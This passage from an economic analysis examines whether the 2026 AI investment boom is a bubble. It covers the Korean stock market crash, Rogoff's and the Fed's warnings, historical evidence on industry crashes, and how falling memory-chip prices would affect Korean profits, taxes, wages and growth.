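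Shortages are also an ambiguous sign. The dot-com boom left behind unused cables, while today's data centres lack chips, electricity and grid equipment. A shortage of chips helps a chipmaker by raising the price of memory, but a shortage of electricity can hurt it by stopping a customer from opening the building that the memory was meant for. At least 47 major American data-centre projects had been delayed or withdrawn, or were awaiting permission, in 2026, according to Financial Times figures in The Korea Daily's *AI bubble* (2026). The investment firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of planned projects were realistic. The BIS adds that shortages encourage companies to sign long contracts to secure supply, which makes any later disappointment more expensive.

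The veteran investor Howard Marks thinks that when enough people worry about a bubble, their caution keeps it from growing too large. Worry is widespread in late 2026, but the hyperscalers still plan to spend more. Alphabet alone expects its capital spending to rise from about 200 billion dollars in 2026 to more than 300 billion in 2027.

The case for a bubble seems stronger for the investment than for the technology. People use AI heavily and will probably use it far more. But the spending assumes that they will pay several hundred billion dollars a year for it before the current chips wear out, which is much less certain.

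### How investors lose money on a technology that works

Investors lose money on successful technologies when they pay too much at the start or when competition forces prices down. If five AI companies each build enough capacity to serve the whole market, they have to cut prices to fill it, and shareholders get a poor return even though users benefit from the lower prices.

Cisco is a good example because, like Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, it supplied equipment to the companies driving an investment boom. Its routers and switches direct internet traffic, and investors who bought its shares in 2000 were right about the internet's importance. The shares closed at 80.06 dollars on 27 March 2000, about 222 times Cisco's earnings of 36 cents per share that financial year. By October 2002 they had fallen 89%, to 8.60 dollars.

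The company's annual sales tripled from 18.9 billion dollars in 2000 to 56.7 billion in 2025, and earnings per share rose about sevenfold, to 2.55 dollars. But the shares did not close above their old peak until 10 December 2025, when they reached 80.25 dollars. Investors were then paying about 31 times earnings, down from 222 at the old peak, so the rise in earnings per share had only offset the fall in what they would pay for each dollar of earnings. American consumer prices had also nearly doubled, so someone who bought at the peak and held for almost 26 years had lost close to half their purchasing power, excluding dividends.

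Korea's memory makers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, face a somewhat different danger from Cisco's, because their profits depend on high memory prices and could shrink if those prices fall. Cisco's shares were expensive compared with its profits, and most of the damage came when investors decided the shares were worth less.

### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

Four days after Rogoff spoke in Seoul, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve described a similar outcome as one of three possibilities. Kevin Warsh told a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 that the Fed's staff had begun to model how AI might affect the economy. The Herald Business reporter 정 (2026), in *美연준 워시 “AI 투자 거품 꺼지면 실업률 급등…3대 시나리오 분석*, sets out all three:

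| Scenario | Growth | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises productivity and workers share the gains | stays above its long-run average | close to full employment |
| AI replaces many workers | above its long-run average | unemployment rises |
| AI disappoints investors | slows | unemployment rises notably |

In the disappointing scenario, heavy investment and rising share prices come first. Then "expected returns could turn down and equity valuations could fall", Warsh said, according to the Associated Press report *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). Rogoff predicted roughly this, but Warsh said only that it could happen. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he called the three cases "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said the most accurate one was probably among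 the many others the staff could have drawn up.

The speech is therefore weak evidence that a bust is coming, but better evidence that planning for one has become respectable. Warsh had previously spoken of AI mostly as a way to make the economy more efficient, and according to Rugaber, he spent more time on its dangers in this speech than in earlier ones.

The three scenarios would probably affect Korea differently. If AI replaces workers, Americans could lose their jobs while data centres kept buying Korean memory chips. Only the scenario in which AI disappoints directly threatens the orders Korea's boom depends on.

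Warsh did not discuss inflation, which worries many of his colleagues. They blame data-centre construction for pushing up the price of chips, electricity and copper, and several signalled that they wanted to raise interest rates further. Higher rates could end the boom even if AI proves as profitable as investors expect, because they reduce what future profits are worth today. A profit of 100 dollars in ten years is worth 68 dollars now at an interest rate of 4%, but only 56 dollars at 6%. Shares in a company that expects most of its profits that far ahead would fall by about a sixth, even if its business had not changed. The BIS also names higher interest rates as a possible trigger for a sharp fall in share prices.

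This makes the date of a burst even harder to predict, because a forecaster has to be right about inflation, interest rates and lenders' confidence as well as AI's profits.

### Can anyone predict a crash?

The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for work on asset prices, doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and argues that nobody has shown how to predict the fall. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested this argument in *Bubbles for Fama*.

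"Bubbles for Fama" identified 40 run-ups since 1928 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude mere recoveries, it also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. In 21 of the 40 cases the industry then crashed, which the paper defined as a fall of 40% or more from a peak within the next two years. An average industry had a 14% chance of such a crash in any two-year period, so a crash was almost four times as likely after a run-up.

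Steeper rises ended in crashes more often. Of the 15 industries that rose by 150% or more on the same measures, 12 crashed. The researchers repeated the exercise in 31 other countries, where 53 of 107 run-ups ended in a crash.

However, an investor who sold every industry after it had doubled would not have gained much on average. The 40 industries rose another 7% in the following year, then fell back by the end of the second to about the level at which the investor would have sold. The 19 that did not crash gained 46% over the two years, offsetting losses in the others. Healthcare shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. Fama was right about average returns, but crashes do become much more likely after such a rise, as people who worry about bubbles argue.

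Even the industries that did crash usually kept rising after the researchers' method flagged them. On average, their prices rose another 30% and peaked about five months later, but individual cases varied widely. During the dot-com boom, the method flagged German technology shares 23 months before their peak and Swiss ones right at the peak. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

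Some warning signs helped distinguish the run-ups that ended in crashes from the others. Prices in the industries that crashed had tended to swing more and rise more abruptly, young companies had done better than old ones, and companies had issued more shares. Alphabet used to buy back its own shares on a large scale and now sells new ones, which fits the pattern. Sales growth did not help identify the American industries that would crash, which weakens the argument that the AI boom must be safe because revenue at companies like Google is growing so fast.

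The study's forty cases are a small sample, and they overlap. Four come from the dot-com boom, so there are fewer separate episodes than industries. The study also covers share prices, not investment, and a 40% fall in shares does not always cause a recession. Still, it gives a better idea of the odds than a handful of famous bubbles. After a rise as steep as those in the study, the chance of a crash within two years ranges from about even to very high.

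Rogoff is reportedly more certain than this, but he set no deadline. If an average industry had an independent 14% chance of a crash in each two-year period, it would have a 78% chance of at least one crash in 20 years. A forecast that AI shares will fall steeply at some point would therefore probably come true even without a bubble. The narrower claim that matters for Korea is that the shares will fall while the country still depends on chips, and that investment will fall with them.

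People who name a date risk being wrong. GMT Eight's *Learning From History* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Dhaval Joshi of BCA Research, an investment research firm, argued from history that the wave of AI investment was likely to end that year. With less than a month of 2026 left, the hyperscalers have committed to more spending than ever. In July, according to 许, Kim Young-ik expected the turning point around 2027, when investors might stop funding unprofitable AI companies.

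### Rogoff's own forecasts

Rogoff's best-known successful prediction was also well timed. On 19 August 2008 he told a conference in Singapore that a large American bank would fail within months, saying "we're going to see a whopper". The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt 27 days later. The financial crisis was already a year old when he spoke, and another investment bank, Bear Stearns, had needed a rescue in March. Rogoff had to judge how far a visible crisis would spread, which is easier than predicting when a boom will end.

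Rogoff was right about the danger in China's property market, but his first warning came about eleven years early. In July 2010 he said on Bloomberg Television that the market was beginning to collapse and that this would hit the banks. Chinese housing had some weak years after that, but prices in the big cities rose for most of the next decade, and the long slump started only in 2021, when the developer Evergrande ran out of money. Rogoff warned again in 2020, about a year before the slump, when he and the economist Yuanchen Yang estimated that property and related industries made up 29% of China's economy and argued that this left it very vulnerable.

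He was wrong about bitcoin in a different way, because he misjudged politics and demand, not just timing. In March 2018, when one bitcoin cost about 11,000 dollars, Rogoff told CNBC that a price of 100 dollars in ten years was much more likely than 100,000. It passed 100,000 dollars in December 2024. In August 2025 he said publicly that he had expected the United States to regulate cryptocurrencies more sensibly, had underestimated how much people would use bitcoin for payments in the underground economy, and had not foreseen that senior officials would hold large amounts of it themselves.

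Rogoff had also warned about the AI boom well before he came to Seoul. Oliver Wyman Forum's *Economist Sees Warning Signs Amid The Stock Market Rally* (2025) reports his view, from a September 2025 interview, that investors might be repeating the mistake of those who had ignored the American housing bubble. He was talking mainly about American markets, but a Korean who sold shares because of his warning would have missed the KOSPI's rise from near 3,400 to about 9,100 the following June. In the same interview he said that AI would be "bigger than the printing press" in the long run, so his warning did not come from doubts about the technology.

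A few famous forecasts aren't enough to calculate Rogoff's success rate, because people remember the most spectacular ones and forget the rest. But they suggest that his judgement is most useful when borrowers have taken on too much debt. He did well on banks and property, where this had happened, and badly on bitcoin, where debt mattered much less. In 2024 the AI boom looked more like bitcoin in this respect, because the hyperscalers were paying for it mostly out of their own cash. By late 2026 they were borrowing heavily, which makes the boom more like the cases he judged well. Even in those cases, he was better at identifying the danger than at predicting when it would hit.

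### What an undated warning is good for

Rogoff said prices might triple first, so his undated warning gives an investor little help in deciding when to sell. If a share that costs 100 today tripled and then fell 60%, it would end at 120, still 20% above today's price. If it fell 60% straight away, it would end at 40, and an investor who sold at 100 would have avoided a loss of 60. The warning would be correct in both cases, but selling today would be better than holding only in the second.

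A government considering a permanent programme can decide whether it is affordable without knowing when the boom will end. Suppose it promises new benefits that cost 10 a year for 30 years, or 300 in total, and the extra tax from chips covers them only while the boom lasts. The government would have to find 290 elsewhere if the boom ended after one year and 260 if it ended after four, which is only about a tenth less.

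The size of the lasting gain matters much more to this decision. If a third of the extra tax revenue survived the bust, it would cover a third of the programme in every later year, cutting the government's bill from 290 to about 193. The Bank of Korea's forecasters expect part of the boom to last, so the government may be able to afford some permanent spending, provided it bases that spending on the revenue it would still have after a bust.

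## Had the bubble already burst in Seoul when Rogoff spoke?

Korean share prices had already crashed when Rogoff spoke at the Bank of Korea. The KOSPI closed that day, 12 November 2026, 41% below its June record, and Samsung Electronics and SK hynix were together worth about half their peak value. But an AI bubble consists of investment as well as prices, and AI investment was still growing, as were Korea's chip profits and exports.

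### From 2,400 to 9,114 and back

The KOSPI rose from about 2,400 at the start of 2025 to 4,214.17 at the end of the year, according to 每日经济新闻's *韩国综指收跌0.16%* (2026). It then more than doubled in less than six months, passing 8,000 on 26 May 2026 and 9,000 on 18 June, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI tops another historic milestone 9,000 on chip rally* (2026).

Few companies shared in the rise. Kiwoom Securities calculated that chips accounted for about 97% of the increase since the start of the year in analysts' profit forecasts for KOSPI companies (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI slips from record high amid US-Iran uncertainty*). As the index passed 9,000, an opposition leader complained that only 109 shares had risen while 791 had fallen.

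Newspapers often date the peak to 19 June, when the index reached 9,385.59 during trading before closing at 9,052.42. The highest close was 9,114.55 on the next trading day, 22 June, as 임 (2026) reports in *코스피, 또 사상 최고치…9,114.55 마감*. The choice between these two peaks explains most of the disagreement about the size of the fall. By 15 October the index had fallen 40.8% from the 19 June high but 39.1% from the record close. Closing prices make the fairer comparison because very few people buy at the day's highest price.

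| Date (2026) | KOSPI at close | Distance from record close |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 9,114.55 | record |
| 28 July | 6,023.63 | −33.9% |
| 22 September | 7,017.91 | −23.0% |
| 15 October | 5,554.22 | −39.1% |
| 6 November | 5,059.69 | −44.5% |
| 12 November (Rogoff's remarks) | 5,342.73 | −41.4% |
| 17 November | 4,968.48 | −45.5% |
| 4 December | 5,241.55 | −42.5% |

Korean chip shares have fallen far enough to count as a crash by the standard of *Bubbles for Fama*. Yet on 4 December the index was still 24% higher than at the end of 2025 and more than twice as high as at the start of 2025. Early buyers still had large gains, but investors who bought SK hynix at the close on 19 June, for 2,764,000 won a share, had lost 55%.

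### What set off each fall

The July crash began after ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of DRAM, started trading on the Shanghai stock exchange on 27 July and investors eagerly bought its shares. The next day the KOSPI fell 10.84%, SK hynix 14.65% and Samsung Electronics 13.39%, according to *'Black Tuesday'* (Lee, 2026). Analysts blamed the prospect of stronger Chinese competition, along with high chip share prices, tension in the Middle East and doubts about how long AI investment would last. Before that day, the index had fallen by about a quarter from its peak.

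Park (2026) reports in *KOSPI loses early gains as US tech rally fails to lift market* that the KOSPI recovered to 7,017.91 by 22 September. It then fell for seven trading days in a row, losing about 20%, or more than 1,100 trillion won of market value. On the last of those days, 15 October, it dropped 7.57%.

This time the trouble started in the American bond market. US consumer prices had risen 3.7% in the year to September, more than investors expected, which made them fear further interest-rate rises. *Black Thursday* (Lee, 2026) reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds climbed above 5.3%. Higher yields raise borrowing costs for the companies that build data centres on credit. Shares in Oracle fell 8.83%, and those in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 15.46%.

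CoreWeave's bonds gave investors a more specific reason to worry. The yield on its unsecured bonds, which give lenders no claim on particular assets if the company fails, had jumped to 15%, according to 윤 (2026), in *코스피·코스닥 7% 폭락 마감⋯증시 동반 '패닉'*. That yield indicates roughly what new lenders would demand, not what CoreWeave pays on its existing debt. Suppose a company borrows 10 billion dollars for equipment that lasts six years. To repay the loan, the equipment has to earn about 2.2 billion a year after running costs at 9% interest, and about 2.6 billion at 15%. Some data centres that were worth building at the lower rate would lose money at the higher one, and nobody would order memory for them.

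The fear about CoreWeave eased within a month. *코스피, 약보합 마감 '5400선' 탈환 실패⋯기관 '팔자'* (성, 2026) reports that the company had strong third-quarter results and that its shares rose almost 25% in the American session before Rogoff's lecture. The KOSPI still fell 0.61% on the day he spoke.

A political shock came in between, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American midterm elections and investors expected stricter rules for data centres. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, said that projects there should wait until residents had safeguards. The KOSPI fell 5.28% on 5 November. Park's *Black Friday* (2026) reports that on 6 November the index dropped more than 8% within three minutes of opening, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes. This kind of circuit breaker applies when the index stays at least 8% below the previous day's close for one minute. The Korea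 Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counted the halt as the tenth of the year, while other reports counted it as the eleventh.

After Rogoff's warning, the index fell below 5,000, then rose for six days to 5,518.27 on 3 December. The next day it lost 5.01%. According to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026), The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was falling short of the company's own target because its latest model was selling slowly.

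### Less demand, or a smaller share of it?

Rogoff warned about a fall in demand. If AI companies earn too little and stop building, they will buy less memory from every supplier. CXMT poses a different danger, because it could take orders from Samsung Electronics and SK hynix while AI spending keeps growing. The hyperscalers would benefit, since they would pay less for memory. Korea could therefore suffer a chip slump without an AI bust.

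American share prices help distinguish these fears. The night before the KOSPI's 10.84% fall in July, the main index of American chip shares lost only 2.23%, which suggests investors were worried mainly about Korea. Before the November halt, Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3% (윤, 2026, *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*). Investors were then worried about AI as a whole. The October fall had mixed causes, since Korean reports attributed it to both Chinese memory chips and American interest rates.

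The Marxist economist Michael Roberts (2026) says in *Asian AI bubble bursts* that CXMT's share of the world DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and that CXMT has introduced a much cheaper memory for data-centre servers. At first sight, this should do Korea little harm. A fall in all other makers' combined share from 96% to 90% would cut their sales by about 6% in a market of unchanged size, and DRAM prices have more than doubled.

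The larger risk is to the price. Suppose customers want 100 units of memory and existing makers can supply 95. Customers bid against one another and push the price far above the cost of production. If a newcomer adds 10 units, only about a tenth of the market, there are 5 more than anyone wants, and every maker has to cut its price. By November this had not happened to standard DRAM, whose contract price was 13% higher than in July. It may take longer, as CXMT needs time to build factories and win over large customers.

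The two dangers can also have the same cause. The Korean economist Kim Young-ik said in July that Apple was lobbying the American government for permission to use Chinese memory, and that Meta was considering renting out some of its AI infrastructure. Apple's plan threatened Korea's share of demand, while Meta's suggested that demand itself might be weaker than expected. Kim saw both as signs that technology companies were struggling to earn a return on their spending, and said chip shares had dropped sharply after each piece of news, according to 许.

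By late October CXMT's own shares had lost more than a quarter of their value. If investors had simply expected China to take Korea's profits, they should have kept their CXMT shares. They may have overpaid at the start, but the fall is also consistent with fear that the whole memory industry would earn less.

### What made the falls so steep

Much of the KOSPI's fall came from Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which made up 57% of the index's value at the June peak. At that weight, a 10% fall in both would take 5.7% off the index even if no other share moved. If they made up about half of the index on 28 July, they caused about 7 of the 10.84 percentage points it lost that day.

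The rest of the market fell too. According to Park's report on the November halt, the two companies were together worth 1,894 trillion won that morning, down from a record 4,174 trillion on 25 June, and made up around 46% of the index. These figures imply that all the other companies together had lost about 29%. Some of them supply chipmakers or data centres, but a fall of that size also suggests investors were selling Korean shares in general.

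Foreigners did much of the selling. On 28 July they sold 4.98 trillion won more than they bought, while individual Koreans bought a net 4.32 trillion. On 15 October foreigners sold a net 3.6 trillion, their eighth day of selling in a row. Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, thought global funds had moved money from emerging-market shares into bonds, which now paid more.

The market lost nearly 400 trillion won of value on 15 October, about 110 times what foreigners sold. The loss can be so much larger than the sales because the latest trade sets the price of every share, including the vast majority that nobody sold. Foreign selling shows who wanted to get out of the market, but it cannot by itself explain why buyers would pay so much less.

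Foreigners were still investing in Korea, buying a net 6.1 trillion won of shares over four trading days to 2 December, according to Park (2026), in *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs*. The won also strengthened, from 1,527 to the dollar on 19 June to 1,322.7 on 4 December, whereas a crisis of confidence in Korea itself would normally have weakened it. The KOSPI had therefore lost about 34% from its peak in dollars, compared with 42.5% in won.

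Small investors who had borrowed to buy shares could be forced to sell. Korean brokers usually require the shares to be worth at least 140% of the loan. If an investor puts in 8 million won and borrows 12 million to buy shares for 20 million, the broker can demand more money once the shares are worth less than 16.8 million, a fall of 16%, and sell them if the investor doesn't pay. SK hynix fell nearly that much in a single day in July. Forced sales push the price down further, which brings more borrowers below the 140% limit.

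Leveraged funds tied to a single share work in a similar way, but they sell automatically. Such a fund typically promises twice the daily gain or loss of one company, such as SK hynix. To keep its exposure at a fixed multiple *L* of its investors' money, it has to trade every day:

amount to sell = investors' money × L × (L − 1) × fall in the share price

A two-times leveraged fund with 1 trillion won from investors starts the day with 2 trillion won of exposure to SK hynix. When the share fell 14.65% on 28 July, that exposure shrank to 1.707 trillion won and the investors' money to 0.707 trillion. To bring its exposure back to twice the investors' money, or 1.414 trillion won, the fund had to sell 293 billion won of it, however low the price was. On days when the share rises, the fund has to buy, so these funds also helped push the price up faster. Regulators were already trying to curb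 demand for them in July.

Borrowing and leveraged funds can explain why the market's one-day falls were so large. They are a weaker explanation for a fall that has lasted more than five months, because investors who think forced sellers have pushed a share too low can buy it cheaply. Small investors bought heavily during the July crash, but the index kept falling.

### A burst bubble or a new price?

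Roberts wrote on 29 October that the Asian AI bubble had burst. In his view, Korean and Chinese companies had put so much money into chips and memory that competition was destroying their profits. China's STAR 50 index of technology companies had fallen 40% since July but still traded at about 100 times its companies' annual earnings. Roberts left open whether the collapse would spread to the United States, where most AI spending takes place.

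Kim had reached a similar view in July, when the KOSPI was down about 25%. He relied on the Buffett indicator, the total value of a country's shares divided by its GDP. He estimated that it was 220% at the end of June, compared with an average of about 70% since 2000. The index has fallen so far since then that the ratio must be much lower, but it is probably still above 120%. Kim did not think the worst was over and advised investors to sell at a profit and hold cash, which would have saved them a further loss of 23% by early December.

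The ratio may overstate the danger in Korea. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix earn most of their money abroad, so their value need not stay in line with Korean GDP. The ratio also compares share prices with GDP, not with profits, which had grown much faster.

The other reading is that investors have merely lowered what they will pay for companies that are doing extremely well. Financial authorities called the October sell-off excessive and pointed to solid earnings. After the November halt, Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset Securities said that demand for HBM and server memory remained firm, and that much of the disputed American regulation concerned new projects from 2028 onwards. An analyst at Samsung Securities, part of the Samsung group, called the doubts about AI profits excessive. The profits they cite are real, but their reassurance deserves some suspicion because governments want calm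 markets and brokers want customers.

A rough calculation suggests how much of their 2026 profit investors expected the chipmakers to keep earning. Shin estimates that Korean chip companies will make nearly 700 trillion won in operating profits in 2026, or about 525 trillion after tax at 25%. Investors who want a return of 10% a year should pay ten times the annual profit they think a company can earn indefinitely. At their peak, the two chipmakers were worth 4,174 trillion won, which implies lasting profits of about 417 trillion a year, or 80% of the 2026 after-tax figure. At the November low of 1,894 trillion, the implied share was 36%.

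The calculation ignores growth, the companies' cash and Samsung's other businesses, and nervous investors may want a return of more than 10%. At a required return of 15%, the November price implies that 54% of the profits will last. At either rate, investors were pricing in a steep fall in profits. Even at their peak, the Korean chipmakers' shares cost only about eight times expected profits for 2026, compared with 222 times for Cisco in 2000. They looked cheap unless the profits were a product of the bubble, as Roberts and Kim suspect.

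Higher interest rates can't explain a fall of this size, because Korea's chipmakers are making enormous profits now rather than far in the future. Most of the fall must reflect lower expectations of profit, greater fear of losing it, or an earlier price that was too high.

### Why exports could keep rising

The investors who sold could still be right despite record exports. November's exports consist of chips that customers ordered earlier, many under long contracts, while share prices depend on profits over many years. Exports and share prices can therefore diverge for months. In 2018 SK hynix's shares peaked in May, but Korea's chip exports kept growing until September and then fell steeply. Korea's exports in late 2026 could be at record levels even if AI companies were about to cut their spending in 2027.

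Falling shares do not prove that a slump is coming either. Investors who sold in the July crash because they feared an early end to high profits were wrong about the next quarter, when both chipmakers earned more than ever, though they may still be right about 2028. The swings in share prices between July and December, including a rise of 17% in eight weeks, suggest that investors were guessing too.

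The crash in Seoul's share prices was not enough to cause a recession, at least within a few months. The KOSPI had lost a third of its value by the end of July, and household spending slipped in the third quarter, but GDP still grew 1.0%. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix pay for their factories largely out of profits, so a low share price does not force them to stop building. The hyperscalers would probably have to cut their orders before Korea felt the pain Rogoff predicted, and as of early December they were still planning to spend more.

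## How would a fall in AI spending spread through Korea?

A cut in AI spending would reach Korea mainly through the price of memory chips. Chipmakers' profits would fall within a quarter or two, and tax revenue and factory building within about a year. Most households would feel it later and less, unless they worked in the industry or had borrowed heavily. The Bank of Korea estimates that several shocks at once would lower growth to 3.4% in 2027 and 2.1% in 2028. Those figures understate the loss, because real GDP leaves out price changes and a fall in memory prices would reduce Korea's income much more than its output.

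### From a smaller order to a lower price

A hyperscaler can keep growing and still order far less memory. Suppose it runs 100,000 servers and had planned to add 50,000 next year. If it adds only 25,000, its capacity still grows by a quarter, but its orders for servers, and for the memory in them, are half what it had planned.

Buyers' inventories can make the fall steeper. A company that uses 100 memory modules a month might keep 300 in stock because it fears a shortage. If it cuts its use to 80 a month and still wants three months' supply, it needs only 240 in stock. It can use up the extra 60 over three months by ordering 60 a month instead of 80, so a 20% cut in use becomes a 40% cut in orders.

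In its November analysis of the boom, the Bank of Korea named four possible causes of a downturn: AI services might take longer to make money, AI companies might struggle to raise funds, new memory factories might start producing, or buyers of ordinary memory might balk at the price. 홍 reports that some businesses have already switched to cheaper AI services. The Bank also thinks financial markets now affect chip demand directly, partly because AI companies keep some of their borrowing off their balance sheets. A scare in the bond market could therefore reduce orders within months, much faster than a new factory could add supply.

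Prices of memory chips for immediate delivery can drop within days of bad news. Contract prices, which chipmakers and their large customers typically renegotiate every month or quarter, take a little longer. Both can fall a long way because a memory factory is expensive to build but fairly cheap to run. Its owner has a reason to keep producing as long as a chip sells for more than the cost of its materials, power and labour. Chipmakers usually cut production only after prices have fallen steeply, and export volumes then fall too.

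The contract price of standard DRAM still rose in November 2026, but by only 2%, the smallest monthly increase since July in the figures that 박 reports. If the price halved from 51 dollars to 25.50, it would still be about 30% higher than a year earlier. So Korea could suffer a severe loss of income without memory becoming cheap by past standards.

### Why price and volume matter differently

Korea had a trade surplus of 48.61 billion dollars in November 2026, according to Xinhua. The table shows what would have happened that month if either the price or the volume of memory exports had been half as large:

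| | Actual | Memory prices halve | Memory volumes halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory exports | $56.9bn | $28.5bn | $28.5bn |
| All chip exports | $63.0bn | $34.5bn | $34.5bn |
| All exports | $121.6bn | $93.2bn | $93.2bn |
| Trade surplus | $48.6bn | $20.1bn | a little over $20.1bn, because chipmakers import fewer materials |
| Real GDP | | almost unchanged at first | falls at once |

Export income drops by 23% whether chip prices or sales volumes halve. But real GDP values chips at fixed prices, so it falls at once only if factories produce fewer of them. Suppliers then also lose orders, and some workers lose their jobs. If only the price halves, factories stay just as busy, but their owners earn far less.

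The terms of trade, an index of export prices relative to import prices, measure this kind of loss. If memory prices halved and all other prices stayed the same, the index would fall from 100 to about 77, and Korea would have to export 30% more to pay for the same oil, food and machinery. Real gross domestic income includes this loss because it adjusts real GDP for what the country's exports can buy.

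If memory prices halved for a full year and volumes stayed at November's level, Korea would lose about 342 billion dollars, or 450 trillion won, which is roughly 15% of its GDP of about 3,000 trillion won. Foreign shareholders own a large part of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix and would bear some of the loss, but it would still be very large. The fall in prices would hardly show in real GDP at first.

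The effect would show later, as companies, the government and households that had lost income spent less. The chip industry's weight in the growth figures would also shrink, so the same rise in output would add less to the next year's growth.

Rising export prices were the main cause of the 2026 improvement in Korea's terms of trade, but not of the three earlier ones. *한은 "반도체 수출 호황···내수 파급효과 예년보다 커"* (김, Newsway, 2026) reports that the Bank of Korea therefore expected the latest gain to do more for consumption and investment. In 2015 and 2016, for example, cheap oil left companies with more money, but weak global demand gave them little reason to invest it. High chip prices provide both the money and a reason to invest it. A fall in chip prices would presumably remove both, and so be more dangerous for investment than a rise in oil prices that cost Korea the same amount.

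The Bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, has therefore advised people to watch chip prices more closely than the chipmakers' shares, Choi reports in *The ‘price’ of semiconductor determines the signs of recovery in domestic demand*.

### Profits, factories and suppliers

When chip prices fall, a chipmaker's costs barely change, so almost all of the lost revenue comes out of profit. If SK hynix had sold the same chips at half the price in the third quarter of 2026, its costs would still have been about 21 trillion won, and its operating profit would have been about 31 trillion instead of 83 trillion, a drop of 63%. A price cut of about 80% would have eliminated the profit.

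Factory building reacts more slowly than profit. A company that has nearly finished a factory usually completes it, because it can't recover the money already spent, but postpones the next one. Cuts would therefore probably start with orders for new machines and reach construction sites over the following year or two. Investment has a long way to fall, because spending on equipment grew 4.1% in the third quarter alone, according to *韩央行警告* by the Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026).

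The direct damage to GDP would depend on how much of that equipment Korea makes itself. Suppose IT companies spend the equivalent of 3% of GDP on equipment, buy half of it abroad, and then cut this spending by a third. Half of the cut would fall on imports, so GDP would fall by 0.5%. The final effect would be larger because builders and machinery makers would also lay off staff or reduce overtime.

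If only chip prices fell, suppliers of parts and materials would lose little at first, although chipmakers would soon press them for discounts. A fall in chip volumes would hurt suppliers immediately. By the Bank's ratios, AI-related exports worth 100 trillion won support about 18 trillion won of value added at other Korean firms, or 0.6% of GDP, and about 150,000 jobs, three quarters of the employment growth the Bank expects for 2027. The true number of jobs is probably smaller, because 100 trillion won buys far fewer chips at 2026 prices than it used to, and supplying them takes fewer workers.

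If hyperscalers stopped building AI data centres, exporters of steel, electronic equipment and metals such as copper and aluminium would also lose orders, since KDI (2026) links their recent growth to that construction.

### Bonuses, taxes and share prices

The Bank estimates in 홍 that the chip boom will add about 55 trillion won to Korean wages in 2026, a tenth of the extra value added it creates. Much of this is bonuses, which chipmakers mostly pay after they know the year's results. If profits collapsed in the middle of 2027, workers would still receive large bonuses for 2026 and feel most of the loss in early 2028.

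A Bank of Korea study published in August found that bonuses had raised consumer spending in Icheon, Hwaseong and Cheongju, where the two companies have large factories, by up to 4% compared with other places, according to Money Today (2026). The Bank expected the bonuses to be about five times as large in 2027 but to add at most 0.09 percentage points to national growth. Losing them would therefore seriously hurt shops and restaurants in Icheon but have little effect on the national economy.

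Tax revenue would fall by much more. At half the price, SK hynix's quarterly profit would have been 52 trillion won lower. At a tax rate of 25%, a fall of that size would cost the government about 13 trillion won a quarter from that one company. Korean companies pay part of their corporate tax during the year and the rest the following spring, so the government could lose most of this revenue up to a year after profits fell. By then, it might well have committed the money to new programmes.

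Falling share prices would reduce household spending sooner, but not by much. A Bank study in May 2026 found that Korean households spend only 130 won more for every 10,000 won their shares gain, compared with about 300 to 400 won in other advanced economies. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Households Spend Only 130 Won for Every 10,000 Won Earned*, this is partly because shareholdings are small relative to household income and belong mostly to wealthy people, and because Koreans tend to regard gains on shares as temporary.

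In the crash of 2026, Korea's main stock market lost roughly 3,200 trillion won in value between late June and early November. If households owned 30% of the shares and the Bank's estimate also applied to losses, they would eventually cut their spending by about 12 trillion won, or 0.4% of GDP. That figure may be too high, because many investors had held their gains for only a few weeks and had never spent any of them, though it may be too low for people who had borrowed to invest. Because share prices have already fallen so far, another 30% drop from their early December level would reduce spending by only about 5 trillion won on the same assumptions.

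### The official scenarios

The Bank of Korea publishes an optimistic and a pessimistic chip scenario with its forecasts. 임 and 이 (2026), in *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체…한은 "내년 상반기까지 호황" [종합]*, set out those for August, and EconoTimes reported those for November:

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| August, optimistic | AI spreads faster and earns money in more ways; Korean chipmakers quickly expand capacity and produce fewer faulty chips | 3.5% |
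| August, central | the chip shortage lasts at least until mid-2027 | 2.9% |
| August, pessimistic | AI takes longer to earn money, borrowing costs rise and big technology companies slow their investment considerably | 2.5% |
| November, optimistic | stronger AI investment worldwide; more of the boom reaches Korean consumers and companies | 4.6% |
| November, central | chip volumes, prices and profits stay high, but volumes grow more slowly over time | 4.1% |
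| November, pessimistic | AI investment slows and financial conditions get worse | 3.4% |

The pessimistic scenario lowered growth by 0.4 percentage points in the August forecast and by 0.7 in the November forecast. Part of the difference probably reflects the industry's larger share of the economy. Between the two forecasts, the central projection moved by twice the gap between August's central and optimistic scenarios, so the scenarios illustrate what could happen rather than mark the limits of what is likely.

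The Bank gave a more detailed estimate in an October written reply to National Assembly member Ahn Do-geol. If American technology companies slowed their AI spending in 2027, Korea's chip exports would be 50 to 100 billion dollars lower than forecast and growth about 0.4 percentage points lower. The scenario assumed a 10% fall in chip prices, according to a Reuters story summarised by 中新经纬 (2026) in *韩国央行紧急警告*.

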